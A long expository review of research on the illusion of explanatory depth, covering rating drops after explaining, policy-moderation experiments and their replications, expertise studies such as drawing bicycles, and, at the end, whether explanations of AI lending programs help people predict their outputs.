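Students who thought their first explanations were less complete lowered their ratings more at first and raised them more over the following week. Wilson takes this to suggest that a bigger shock to someone's confidence has a less lasting effect. The pattern could also be due to chance. A student who felt unusually pessimistic at the end of the first visit would have judged her explanation harshly and rated herself low. A week later, in a more ordinary mood, she would rate herself higher.

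Other evidence in Wilson's second experiment, the larger of the two, suggests that the drop in ratings depends on how people feel about their explanations rather than on what the explanations contain. On the first visit, students lowered their ratings more if they thought they had produced less of the possible information or had left out big parts. The number of causal links in the explanation, the only measure that didn't depend on the students' own judgement, no longer clearly predicted the drop (p = .102).

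### Other reasons for a lower second rating

If explaining lowers people's ratings for everything, they may be using the scale differently rather than changing their minds about how much they know. At first, a person might take a 5 for zippers to mean "I understand them well enough". After an experimenter has demanded every step in one continuous chain, she might take a 5 to mean "I could write most of that chain". She would then give herself a 3 even though her opinion of her knowledge hadn't changed, and she would apply the same stricter standard to the items she hadn't explained.

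Meyers and colleagues tried to prevent this in their second and third experiments. Before each set of ratings, they told people to consider how well they could produce an explanation in which each step causes the next. People's first ratings in the second experiment were about half a point lower than in the first, where others had rated the same devices without this instruction. We would expect this from the second view, though the change of participants could also explain it. But the drops barely changed, at 0.36 and 0.44 points instead of 0.39 and 0.54.

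So the stricter standard explains little of the drop, provided that people understood the instruction. Some may not have known what a continuous chain involves until they tried to write one. Even so, those people had been told what standard to use and still misjudged how well they would meet it, which is close to what Rozenblit and Keil meant by an illusion.

People might also guess what the experimenter wants. If a friend asks how well you speak French, has you translate a page, and then asks again, you may suspect that she thought your first answer was too high. Meyers and colleagues point out that people could suspect this even without the translation, because in ordinary conversation a person who repeats a question usually wants a different answer.

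The copiers were also asked twice, so comparing explainers with copiers removes the effect of the repeated question. But being asked to explain a helicopter in full still gives a much stronger hint than copying a paragraph about a bedroom. A person who has just written two vague lines about rotors can easily guess that her rating is supposed to fall. People who explain recipes get a similar hint and don't lower their ratings, so the wish to please may add to the drop but probably can't produce it alone.

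Some of the copiers' drop may come from initial elevation bias, the tendency of people to give higher answers the first time they rate something about themselves than they do later, even if nothing has happened in between. This bias could also explain some of what Wilson found after a week, since ratings that were too high only because they came first would be lower on every later occasion. Researchers could estimate how much of the lasting drop is due to the bias by having a group rate the devices on both visits without explaining any of them.

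Wilson uses the same result to argue against regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. She reasons that if regression had caused the drop, ratings should have gone back up after a week, and they mostly didn't. She is right that regression didn't cause the drop, but there is a simpler reason to think so, which doesn't require a second visit.

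Suppose people rate their understanding of a zipper twice, and only chance changes between the two ratings. The ratings have the same average, 4, and the same spread both times, and the correlation between them is 0.7. A person's second rating should then be, on average, 0.7 times as far from 4 as the first, in the same direction. People who first answered 6 should average 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.4 the second time, because they include more than their share of those who happened to feel confident that day. People who first answered 2 should average 4 − 0.7 × 2 = 2.6, because they include more than their share of those who happened to feel unsure.

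The falls and rises cancel out, so the group's mean stays at 4. Regression by itself can therefore lower a group's mean only if the experimenter selected people or items because their first ratings were high. If she asks only the people who answered 6 to rate zippers again, their mean will fall by 0.6 points even if they do nothing between the two ratings. That is almost as large as the 0.69-point drop in Wilson and Marsh's 2023 study.

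Wilson fixed the sets of devices beforehand and swapped them between groups, and Meyers and colleagues assigned each explanation at random, so neither selected in this way. But in the study of voters during the 2008 presidential primaries, people tried to describe a candidate's position that they thought they understood. A voter's first rating of a position picked for that reason is likely to be a little too high by chance, so her second rating would tend to fall anyway. Regression to the mean can't easily explain why the voters' frame of mind made a difference, but it could have enlarged the drop in both groups.

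The same problem arises when researchers compare whose ratings fell most within an ordinary group. People who start at 6 will tend to fall and people who start at 2 will tend to rise, which can look as if the most confident people have the biggest illusions. A re-rating control group helps with this too, if researchers choose its members and items by the same rule. If people who started at 6 fall by 0.6 points after copying out text and by 1.1 after explaining, only the extra 0.5 points need a psychological explanation.

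## Policies and beliefs: does exposing the illusion change minds?

A voter may strongly support a flat tax because she wrongly thinks she knows what it would do. If so, asking her to explain it might change her rating of her own understanding and also her opinion of the tax. One claim is that people rate their understanding of a policy lower after trying to explain how it works, as they do with devices. A second is that their opinions of the policy also become more moderate.

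Finding that they can't explain how a policy works doesn't necessarily make people's opinions of it more moderate. Someone may favour a flat tax because she thinks it fair for everyone to pay the same rate, and she won't think it less fair when she finds that she can't trace its effects on the economy. Failing to explain a policy could even make an opinion more extreme, since a person who can't say what sanctions on Iran would achieve may oppose them more firmly for that reason.

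In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman argued that people overrate their understanding of policies and that exposing this illusion makes their views more moderate. Later experiments have supported the first claim much better than the second.

### Explaining how a policy works

In their first experiment, they asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies: sanctions on Iran, a higher retirement age, single-payer health care, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, a national flat tax, and merit pay for teachers. They used immigration reform instead of a crossbow as the training example for the 7-point scale. Each person then explained two of the policies and re-rated their understanding of each one right after explaining it.

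The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45, and it fell for all six policies. Everyone in this experiment explained something, so part of the drop may have come from rating twice.

People also rated their position on each policy from 1 ("strongly against") to 7 ("strongly in favor"). The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint, 4, so 1 and 7 both count as 3. Among the 87 people who gave their positions before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. The same change would result if 23 of their 174 positions moved one point towards the middle and the rest stayed the same.

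"Extremism" is a strong word for these opinions, which on average began less than a point and a half from the middle of the scale. The measure also misses some changes of mind. Someone who moves from 6 to 2 has switched sides, but her extremity score is 2 both times.

People who had just written a poor explanation might have felt obliged to soften an opinion they had already given. To check this, the researchers had the other 111 people state their positions only after explaining. Their average extremity was 1.19, compared with 1.41 for the first group before explaining, so the effect doesn't depend on people revising an earlier answer.

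Fernbach and colleagues think that explaining a policy makes people uncertain, and that the uncertainty makes them more moderate. People who were less certain did hold much more moderate positions, with a correlation of −.75 between uncertainty and extremity. But they reported their certainty and their position at about the same time, after explaining. Someone who takes a neutral position because she has never thought much about merit pay will probably say she is uncertain too, whether or not she ever overrated her understanding of it.

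### Explaining compared with giving reasons

The second experiment tested whether any careful thought about a policy makes people more moderate. In it, 47 people explained how policies work, while 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. People can give a reason, such as a value or a feeling, without knowing how the policy would work.

Ratings of understanding fell more among people who explained how the policies worked than among those who listed reasons for their positions. The small drop in the second group came from people who couldn't think of any reason. The explainers' positions also became less extreme, while the extremity of the other group's positions didn't change. Because both groups rated everything twice, re-rating alone can't account for the difference between them.

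The evidence for a difference in extremity was weak, though. The paper reports F(1, 110) = 3.90 and p < .05, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .051. The groups were also uneven, which could easily have happened by chance, but could also have happened because explainers quit or failed the attention check more often.

In the third experiment, 92 people either explained a policy (cap and trade or a flat tax) or gave reasons for their position on it. Each then received a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep, turn down, or donate to a group that campaigned for or against the policy. Among people who had started with the strongest opinions, those who gave reasons were more likely to donate than those who explained the policy. There was no clear difference among people who had started with the weakest opinions.

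The researchers concluded that explaining makes people less likely to donate. But every group either explained or gave reasons, so listing reasons may instead have made people more likely to donate. The paper itself cites earlier research in which people became more extreme after thinking about why they held an opinion.

The researchers suggested that political debates might go better if opponents discussed how a policy works before saying whether they liked it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Extreme Political Attitudes May Stem From an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach says that many psychological processes make people more extreme, and that trying to explain a policy is unusual in making them more moderate.

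### Larger replications

Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to reproduce these results in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. They registered their plans in advance. They ran the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, compared with 112 in the original, and repeated the donation experiment with 343 people.

People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate, and they favoured their own political side as much as before. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Crawford and Ruscio also used a "small telescopes" analysis, which checks whether an effect is so small that the original study would have had little chance of detecting it. Only one of the effects passed this test.

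They did reproduce the older finding that people hold their beliefs more strongly after justifying them. That gives some support to the other reading of the donation experiment, that listing reasons caused the effect.

Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people's positions were more extreme when they had articulated their understanding of a policy. The three studies involved a total of 5,139 people in Hong Kong, in the aftermath of political conflict there, and used more controversial policies than the 2013 experiments. Perhaps people who try to explain a bitterly disputed policy end up arguing for their side of it, which would make the task more like listing reasons.

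People's ratings of their understanding of policies fall fairly reliably, and ratings for mental disorders fall too. As Yılmaz (2021) recounts in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, Zeveney and Marsh found in 2016 that people overrated their understanding of both disorders and devices, but the drop was larger for devices. People rated their understanding of devices higher at first, but rated the two about equally after explaining them. Zeveney and Marsh thought people were more realistic about disorders because they believe nobody understands disorders very well, which is the third view's explanation. Explaining a disorder also lowered ratings more than listing its characteristics did.

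### Does it depend on the issue?

In *The Knowledge Illusion*, Sloman and Fernbach proposed that explaining a policy moderates people's opinions only on issues they judge mainly by results, such as cap and trade. People whose opinions rest on sacred values would keep them even after finding that they don't understand the issue. For example, someone who thinks that assisted suicide is murder isn't basing that opinion on its consequences. They report that explaining had no effect on extreme attitudes to assisted suicide or abortion.

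When Yılmaz asked for details, Sloman described three studies with mixed results. In the first, explaining lowered people's ratings of their understanding and made their views less extreme on issues of consequence but not on issues of value, as the proposal predicts. In the second, ratings of understanding fell for issues of value but not for issues of consequence. In the third, people became more extreme about issues of consequence.

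Yılmaz tested the idea with Turkish students, 241 in one study and 250 in another. To choose the issues, she ran a pilot study in which people rated how far their opinions rested on moral beliefs. The moral issues were banning abortion, banning hunting, paternity leave, and support for Syrian refugees. The non-moral issues included daylight saving time and the age at which children start school. Each student considered two moral and two non-moral policies, and either explained the policies' effects or gave reasons for their own positions.

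| Study and issues | Extra drop in understanding | Extra drop in extremity |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 experiment, mixed policies | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| First Turkish study, non-moral | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| First Turkish study, moral | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Second Turkish study, non-moral | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Second Turkish study, moral | 0.27 | −0.19 |

*How much further ratings fell after explaining than after giving reasons, in standard deviations. The 2013 figures follow from the published F values.*

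If the proposal were right, the figures for extremity would be clearly above zero for the non-moral issues and near zero for the moral ones. All were small, and none was significant. Only one of the four differences in understanding passed the strict threshold Yılmaz had set, and it was for moral issues, where she had expected no difference. Students had initially rated their understanding of those issues much higher, 5.30 against 3.98 in the first study, so the ratings had more room to fall.

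These studies don't rule out a small moderating effect. Yılmaz planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so she could easily have missed an effect half that size. Also, about two in five of the students who were asked to explain wrote nothing about mechanisms for any of the four issues, so they couldn't have discovered gaps in their understanding by trying to explain those mechanisms.

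When Yılmaz left those students out of the first study, explaining moderated opinions more than giving reasons did, but this happened on the moral issues, where under the proposal it shouldn't have. That result is hard to trust because she removed people from only one group, and the explainers who remained did better on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The groups may therefore have differed before anyone explained anything.

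In a later book about conviction, Sloman argues that people rely on sacred values more often than they should, especially on social and political issues, according to Skeptic's *The True Cost of Conviction*. If people treat even tax policy as sacred, the proposal would predict little moderation on most of the questions they argue about. It would also become harder to test, because a researcher could explain any failure to find moderation by saying that the issue had been sacred after all. Measuring moral conviction beforehand, as Yılmaz did, guards against this.

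### What a lower rating does to later judgements

People who find out that they don't understand their favourite policies might become more tolerant of those who disagree with them, even if they keep their own opinions. *I know that I know nothing* (2018) tested this with 492 Americans. They said how far the beliefs of 30 social groups differed from their own, then wrote about the three of ten policies they considered most important. Some explained how the policies work and others gave reasons for their positions. Finally, the participants rated how much they disliked each group, how willing they were to spend time with its members, and how immoral they thought it was.

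Explaining lowered people's ratings of their understanding by 0.24 points, while giving reasons had no clear effect. But people who explained were no more tolerant than people who gave reasons. Disagreement and prejudice were both measured on scales from 0 to 1. Political moderates who gave reasons were 0.26 points more prejudiced against a group that disagreed with them completely than against one that fully shared their views. The gap was 0.23 points for moderates who explained, and the difference between the two gaps was well within chance. Among people with strong political identities, the gap was 0.41 points for those who gave reasons and 0.40 for those who explained.

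Results from an earlier experiment with 296 people suggested that explaining might make moderates more tolerant, but the researchers had not predicted this and the larger study didn't reproduce it. But 41 percent of the people assigned to explain dropped out of the larger study, compared with 25 percent of those assigned to give reasons. Those who left may have found explaining hardest, and might have changed most if they had stayed.

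There is better evidence that failing to explain something changes whose advice people take. In the 2020 study *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues asked people for their opinion on an issue, such as how trade with China affects the US economy, and let them revise it after seeing a consensus. Everyone saw the same consensus, but some people were told it came from professional economists and others that it came from members of the public. The economists had more influence than the public on people who had failed to explain either an economic issue or something unrelated. The researchers did not find this difference among people who hadn't had to explain anything.

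People who follow economists don't necessarily become more moderate. Suppose a person who is neutral about trade with China, at 4 on the scale, moves to 6 because economists favour it. Her position is now 2 points more extreme, although she may have good reason to trust them. A study that measured only extremity would miss that she had become more willing to learn from experts. It is plausible that people follow economists because they feel ignorant, but the 2020 result doesn't establish this, because the researchers tested systematically for lower ratings of understanding only later, with other participants.

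A lower rating of their own understanding may also affect what people buy. Yılmaz reports that Fernbach and colleagues found that people who tend to trust their first answers were willing to pay less for a product after trying to explain how it works. More reflective people didn't lower their ratings of understanding and were willing to pay as much as before or more. A buyer may care about little except whether a gadget will work, whereas a voter can have many reasons for an opinion that don't depend on the details of a policy.

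None of these changes gives people new knowledge of the subject. A voter who lowers her rating of how well she understands cap and trade from 5 to 3 may be more willing to listen to an economist, but she still can't say what will happen to electricity prices if the government lowers the cap. This lack of knowledge matters because people with extreme opinions can be ignorant as well as overconfident. Yılmaz also cites a 2019 study by Fernbach and colleagues in which the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food knew the least about it but thought they knew the most. The researchers didn't ask anyone to explain the technology, so the study doesn't show whether the opponents would have changed their minds if they had found out how little they knew.

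## Does experience or expertise protect people?

People who know a subject well or use a thing every day might judge their own understanding more accurately than people who know little about it.

In *The science of cycology*, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson (2006) tested this with bicycles. She compared people's answers with real bicycles, so she could see directly what they got wrong. Most of the studies described so far instead compare people's self-ratings with their later self-ratings.

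### Drawing a bicycle

Her first group was 81 psychology students, prospective students and parents visiting the University of Liverpool. They rated how well they knew how bicycles work, from 1 to 7. She then gave them a sketch of a bicycle with no pedals, no chain and only part of its frame, and asked them to draw the missing parts. After that, they chose the right frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, which required no drawing skill. Finally, they rated their knowledge again.

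Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously interfere with riding. Some people drew a frame that joined the front wheel to the back one, which would make steering impossible. Some put the pedals where they couldn't drive the chain, for instance at the centre of the front wheel. The chain should run round the pedals and the back wheel, but most people who misplaced it drew it round both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

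| Group | Frame | Pedals | Chain | At least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (81 people) | 12 / 26 | 7 / 4 | 36 / 28 | 44 / 40 |
| Told to think about how it works (94) | 23 / 46 | 11 / 5 | 50 / 43 | 60 / 55 |
| Cycling experts (68) | 3 / 7 | 4 / 1 | 6 / 9 | 9 / 13 |

*Percentage of each group who made each mistake, first in the drawing and then in the choice of pictures*

Lawson told a second group beforehand that wobbly lines didn't matter and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a rider steers. This group made more mistakes than the first. Lawson thinks this is largely because it included more women, who made more mistakes than men in every group. In any case, thinking about the mechanism can't help someone who doesn't know where the chain goes.

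Even among the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97 percent had learned to ride and 45 percent owned a bicycle. When another 58 people did the same tasks with a real bicycle in front of them, only 16 percent made a mistake in the drawing. So people could understand the task and find the answer by looking, but many had not remembered what they had seen hundreds of times. This fits Rozenblit and Keil's suggestion that people mistake being able to see a mechanism for knowing how it works.

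The first group's average rating hardly changed, from 4.6 before the tasks to 4.5 after them. A researcher who looked only at the drop in ratings would have found almost no illusion, although 44 percent of the group had just drawn a bicycle that wouldn't work properly. Nobody had told them the right answers, so someone who confidently drew the chain around both wheels had no reason to lower her rating.

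People who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer mistakes, with a correlation of −.43, so the ratings had some value. But a count of mistakes, like a count of causal links, can't show exactly how far anyone overrated their understanding.

### Riding a bicycle and repairing one

The cycling experts came mostly from cycling groups, and 88 percent of them cycled at least once a week. Only 9 percent made a mistake in the drawing, about a fifth of the rate in the first group. Yet their average first rating was 5.4, less than a point higher than that group's. Their average rose to 5.6 after the tasks.

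But frequent cycling may not explain the difference. In the first two groups, the 30 of 175 people who cycled at least once a month did about as well as the rest. One woman who cycled most days drew a frame that couldn't steer and put the chain in the wrong place. Thirty people is a small sample, and cycling monthly may teach less than cycling daily. Still, if riding taught people how a bicycle works, these riders should have done somewhat better.

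Repairing bicycles may teach more than riding them. Men in the first two groups cycled much less than the women in the expert group, but they had about as much experience of repairs and made about as many mistakes. Lawson argues from this that men's better results can't come from experience with bicycles alone. I think the similar experience of repairs is at least as important, since people have to find out where a chain goes to put it back on, but not to ride. But the expert group included only 18 women, and people who already understand bicycles may be more willing to repair them.

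The experts in Lawson's study passed only an easy test, which didn't cover how gears work or why the angle of the front fork matters. A cyclist who draws the chain correctly could still badly overrate her understanding of steering.

Lawson also describes a mistake of her own. She dives regularly and had carried lead weight belts for years. Once, she swam to a boat to fetch three belts, fastened her own round her waist, took one in each hand and slipped into the water. She sank to the bottom of the harbour and reached the ladder only after dropping the two spare belts. She had known that her own belt left her only just able to float, but years of diving had taught her to use one belt, and she had never had to work out what would happen if she carried three.

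### What a degree leaves behind

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked whether people who have studied explanations and passed exams on them, such as graduates, can judge what they are able to explain. They found that expertise made people more confident about explaining a wide variety of things, but that they were then surprised by how limited their explanations were.

Whether more educated people judged their ability to explain accurately depended on the topic. In the first of three experiments, which used familiar topics, they did. In the second, the topics came from people's own fields of study at college, and the more educated people overrated themselves too. A biology graduate might therefore judge correctly how well she can explain something familiar but overrate how well she can explain photosynthesis.

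Fisher and Keil's third experiment points to forgetting as the reason. People don't recognise how much detail they have forgotten, so they mistake what they once knew for what they know now. The biology graduate may remember that she understood photosynthesis, because she recalls the lectures and her good mark, but she has forgotten most of the steps.

A biologist might overrate her understanding of photosynthesis because she has forgotten some of what she learned, or because she feels ashamed not to know something a biologist ought to know. If forgetting is the cause, she should overrate herself more ten years after her final examination than a week after it, whereas shame should make her overrate herself from the start.

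Shiffrin and colleagues describe the same problem in how scientists understand their own research. A scientist may understand an analysis well when she submits a paper, but after months or years on other projects she may remember little more than the conclusion. They suspect that her notes can make the problem worse, because rereading a few abbreviated lines can make her feel that she understands the analysis again when she doesn't.

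If forgetting is the main cause, regular practice should protect people better than a degree does. An engineer who calculates the load on a beam every week is unlikely to forget how. But she may have forgotten where the formula comes from, or what to do in a case that arises once in ten years, and she won't notice this while working on ordinary beams.

Forgetting can't be the only cause, because people with some knowledge of a subject also claim to know things that don't exist. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, people who were taught the basics of GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material they hadn't been taught, even after the researchers controlled for their test scores. The teaching made people feel more expert and gave them a rough framework that a plausible guess could fit into. The Association for Psychological Science's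 *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes how people who considered themselves experts in personal finance also claimed to know made-up financial terms.

Claims to know invented terms are plainly wrong, whatever scale people use, since nobody can know what such a term means. But saying that a term is familiar is a much weaker claim than saying you could explain it. Also, people who call themselves experts in personal finance may not be experts.

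Other evidence suggests the opposite. Hu and colleagues (2025) combined earlier studies of how well people judge their own learning, and found that the best learners were the ones who judged badly, because they were underconfident. But learning new material well is different from having studied a field years ago, so a good student might underrate what she learned this morning and still overrate how much she remembers from a degree she finished long ago.

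### Doctors, professors and wing designers

Working professionals have both formal study and practice, and they often see the results of their decisions. That might make them better judges of themselves than graduates who never use their degrees. Ylikoski cites a 2006 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, which compared doctors' assessments of themselves with observed measures of their competence, as part of the evidence that accurate self-assessment is difficult. But competence in medicine includes much besides explaining mechanisms, so a doctor might misjudge how well she examines patients and still judge accurately how well she understands the kidney.

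Experts can also have trouble judging other people's explanations. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, which examined how irrelevant neuroscience affects people's view of an explanation, experts were no better than non-experts at telling good explanations from bad ones. The paper also cites an earlier study in which biology professors were less accurate on statements that contradicted basic principles of biology than on statements that agreed with them. Neither finding measures overconfidence, since a professor can answer wrongly while feeling unsure.

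Engineers sometimes know that they don't understand the models they've built. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of mathematical models for designing aeroplane wings, which work even though their developers admit that they can't explain them. Other experts replied that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, already explain wings. Shiffrin and colleagues disagree because the equations become immensely complicated for real turbulence.

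Aircraft manufacturers test new wing designs in a wind tunnel before building them into an aeroplane, just as shipbuilders test hulls in tanks. A designer who overrates her understanding of a wing will find out in the tunnel if her prediction is wrong. This protects passengers even if it doesn't make her a better judge of her own understanding. A profession can therefore be safer than its members' overconfidence would suggest, if it tests the things they are confident about.

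### Why scientists might overrate their understanding

Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the illusion, even though their work gives them more practice at explaining things than most people have. He found little existing research to draw on and calls some of his suggestions "a bit speculative", though he thinks researchers could test all of them.

He points out that scientists think with the same minds as everyone else, and that little in their work corrects this error. Journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods, but not for presenting explanations. Authors usually put their explanations in the discussion section and often leave them vague. Students get no formal training in judging explanations and have to learn how from their teachers.

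Scientists also lack the expert explanations that participants read in the original experiments. A scientist studying an unexplained disease has nothing to compare her explanation with, and her colleagues may disagree about what a good one would look like.

An expert on a disease relies on a lot of knowledge from outside her field that she isn't competent to judge. She goes by the reputations of people who have reasons to sound more certain than they are, so she may believe that scientists as a whole understand the disease better than they do.

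Finally, scientists spend much of their time deciding what to work on next, which requires judging what a future version of a theory might explain. They can easily be unfair without noticing if they judge their own theory by its promise and a rival's by what it has achieved so far.

Keil is more hopeful than Ylikoski about the division of labour in science, citing progress in medicine and engineering as evidence that science works. Both could be right. A hundred researchers may develop a cure that none of them could have developed alone, while each overrates her grasp of the parts the others did.

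Keil also says that scientists fall prey to many of the same illusions as everyone else. The laboratory observations he cites support part of this, since they showed gaps in scientists' theories. But the scientists may already know about those gaps, so showing an illusion would require comparing what they say they understand with what they do understand. Keil's own studies in that paper didn't test scientists.

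Ylikoski suggests seven ways scientists might misjudge their own understanding, some of which arise from the tools of research. For example, an economist may work for years to master a model of the labour market, until she can solve its equations and say which problems it suits. If she mistakes her understanding of the model for an understanding of the labour market, she will be too sure of what happens when a city raises its minimum wage.

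Scientists may also confuse being sure that something is true with understanding it. Good trials can make a doctor certain that a drug works even when nobody knows how. Scientists may also collect more and more facts about what came before an event without asking which of those facts explain it. And they may never be puzzled by something familiar, so they won't try to explain it and won't discover that they can't.

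### How well do scientists understand a straight line?

In their 2026 essay, Shiffrin and colleagues claim that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. To show how far this goes, they chose linear regression, a method that most scientists use and think they understand. It finds the straight line that best describes how one quantity varies with another.

They begin with a difficulty called Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when someone combines the groups. Their example comes from Canadian data of the 1970s on the number of children per family:

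| Language at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

French-speaking families were larger on average than English-speaking families both in Quebec and outside it, yet smaller in the country as a whole. This happened because families of both kinds were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3 percent of the French-speaking families lived but only 6.1 percent of the English-speaking ones. The French average is therefore 0.853 × 1.80 + 0.147 × 2.14 = 1.85, close to the Quebec figure, while the English average is 0.061 × 1.64 + 0.939 × 1.97 = 1.95, close to the figure for the other provinces.

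Experts agree about Simpson's paradox once they see it, but they still disagree about a puzzle involving regression to the mean that the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967. Suppose the girls at a school weigh 50 kg on average and the boys 60 kg, both in September and in June. Individual pupils gain or lose weight, and a pupil's June weight is on average 0.7 times as far from the mean for their sex as their September weight was.

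Suppose a girl and a boy both weigh 55 kg in September. She is heavy for a girl, so her expected weight in June is 50 + 0.7 × 5 = 53.5 kg. He is light for a boy, so his is 60 − 0.7 × 5 = 56.5 kg. A statistician who compares boys and girls of equal starting weight will conclude that boys gain 3 kg more than girls, although neither group's average has changed.

Lord thought this conclusion absurd, but respected statisticians have defended it ever since. Shiffrin and colleagues agree with Lord. They point out that the same method, applied backwards from the June weights, implies that boys gain more weight than girls between June and September of the *previous* year.

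The dispute is good evidence that regression is harder than it looks, but weaker evidence that scientists overrate their understanding of it. The statisticians disagree partly about which question to ask, and nobody measured how well they thought they understood regression. The essay relies on such examples and reports no experiment on scientists.

One example comes close to the illusion itself. In the 1690s, somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three results with dice was the most likely. He calculated the right answer but gave a wrong explanation, which would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. Anyone who checked only his calculation would have thought he understood the problem completely.

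Shiffrin and colleagues also rely on the idea that no scientific explanation is ever complete. That may be true, but people with an incomplete understanding have an illusion only if they think it is complete. A layperson can deserve a 7 on the crossbow scale without knowing any metallurgy. The wing designers who admitted that they couldn't explain their models were under no illusion.

The essay suggests that scientists are most likely to overrate their understanding of things that look simple, whereas they will probably admit that they don't fully understand something complicated, such as the climate. Researchers could test this by asking scientists to rate their understanding of regression and then giving them Lord's puzzle. The ratings would need to be private, because reviewers and editors prefer strong conclusions, and a scientist may sound more certain in print than she is.

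### Making explanations easier to check

Ylikoski doesn't expect scientists to get much better at sensing how well they understand. He recommends that they write their explanations out more fully, so that other people can find the gaps.

One way is to turn an explanation into an argument in which the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose a doctor says that a drug lowers blood pressure because it widens the blood vessels. Wider vessels resist blood flow less, but the pressure will fall only if the heart doesn't make up for this by pumping much more. The original explanation left that assumption out, and writing it down lets a colleague ask whether it is true.

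People can also state exactly what an explanation is meant to explain, in the form "why this *rather than* that". Two doctors who seem to disagree about why a patient recovered could both be right if one is explaining why she recovered rather than died, and the other why it took three days rather than ten.

Shiffrin and colleagues also worry that scientists often use statistical procedures they understand much less well than the people who developed them, and that reviewers rarely take the time to check. The essay recommends that authors support a complicated analysis with a simpler one that readers can follow.

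No experiment had tested remedies of this kind when Ylikoski wrote, and he warns that readers find it hard to learn to judge how well they have understood a text. He also admits that a formal argument can hide some faults. A circular argument is valid, because its conclusion follows from itself. An argument can also be valid when a vague phrase stands in for a mechanism. A doctor could use "The drug acts on the vessels in a way that lowers pressure" as a premise in a valid argument and still be unable to say what would happen if she doubled the dose.

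## Explanations of AI systems: feeling informed and predicting behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, people had to produce an explanation, and many found that they couldn't. People who use an AI system are usually given an explanation instead. A lender might see that a program estimates an applicant's risk of default at 60 percent, with a list of the facts that raised or lowered the figure. She doesn't have to explain the program herself, so she doesn't find out which parts she couldn't explain.

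In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), Mueller, Veinott and colleagues warn that extra explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without helping people understand it any better. They want explanations to produce justified trust, so a good explanation of a bad system should make people trust it less.

### Predicting what a program will do

Researchers can test the lender's understanding by asking her to predict the program's output. In forward simulation, she sees an applicant's details and predicts the risk the program will assign. In counterfactual simulation, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes it, she sees an applicant's details, the program's output and an explanation, then predicts what the output would be if the details were different. Ylikoski bases his account of understanding on what-if questions of this kind.

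If a lending program is usually right, someone who can tell a safe borrower from a risky one will often predict its answers without reading any explanation. A high score for predicting them therefore doesn't show that an explanation helped, so researchers also need to know how well people predict without one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase experiment to test whether people and language models predict a model's behaviour better after seeing its explanations.

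An explanation can be accurate and still lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a program uses only two facts, whether applicants are self-employed and whether they live in the country. It predicts a risk of 60 percent for those who are both and 20 percent for everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 30 percent.

Such predictions are often explained with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The method takes the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average, here 30 points, and divides it among the facts about her. Self-employment and living in the country matter equally in this case, so each gets 15 points.

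The lender may wrongly conclude that self-employment adds 15 points to anyone's risk, when an applicant who lives in town is given a 20 percent risk whether or not she is self-employed. The explanation correctly accounted for one prediction, but the lender also needed to know how self-employment and location jointly affect the predicted risk.

People may not notice when an explanation leaves something out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several ways of explaining a model, a program that has learned from data how to make predictions. People understood the stated information well in the explanations they found easiest, but did badly on what those explanations left unspecified.

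### Judging loans with a program's help

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, combined the rating procedure with a prediction test. Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 others did it alone online. Few of them had practical knowledge of AI.

All participants played a private lender on a fictional website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a program's estimate of the risk of default. The program combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. Shading based on Shapley values marked the facts that raised the estimated risk in red and those that lowered it in blue. Participants could also call up new requests, or invent a borrower and see what the program would predict.

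Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the facts the program used and what it predicted. A 4 meant they understood which facts mattered more than others. A 7 meant they also knew how much each value mattered and how the facts might interact.

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
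| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the program's answers | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

*Mean rating of understanding at each stage*

The test had eight questions. In six, people chose which of five ranges, such as 0 to 20 percent, the program's estimate would fall into. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers would get the highest or lowest estimate. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing.

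People could predict slightly better than chance, and those working alone stayed confident until they saw their results. Writing an explanation hardly changed their ratings. They spent 6.7 minutes on it, compared with 10.9 minutes for the moderated group, and had explored the explanations they were given for less than half as long. Asking people to explain a system may do little to correct their overconfidence if they rush.

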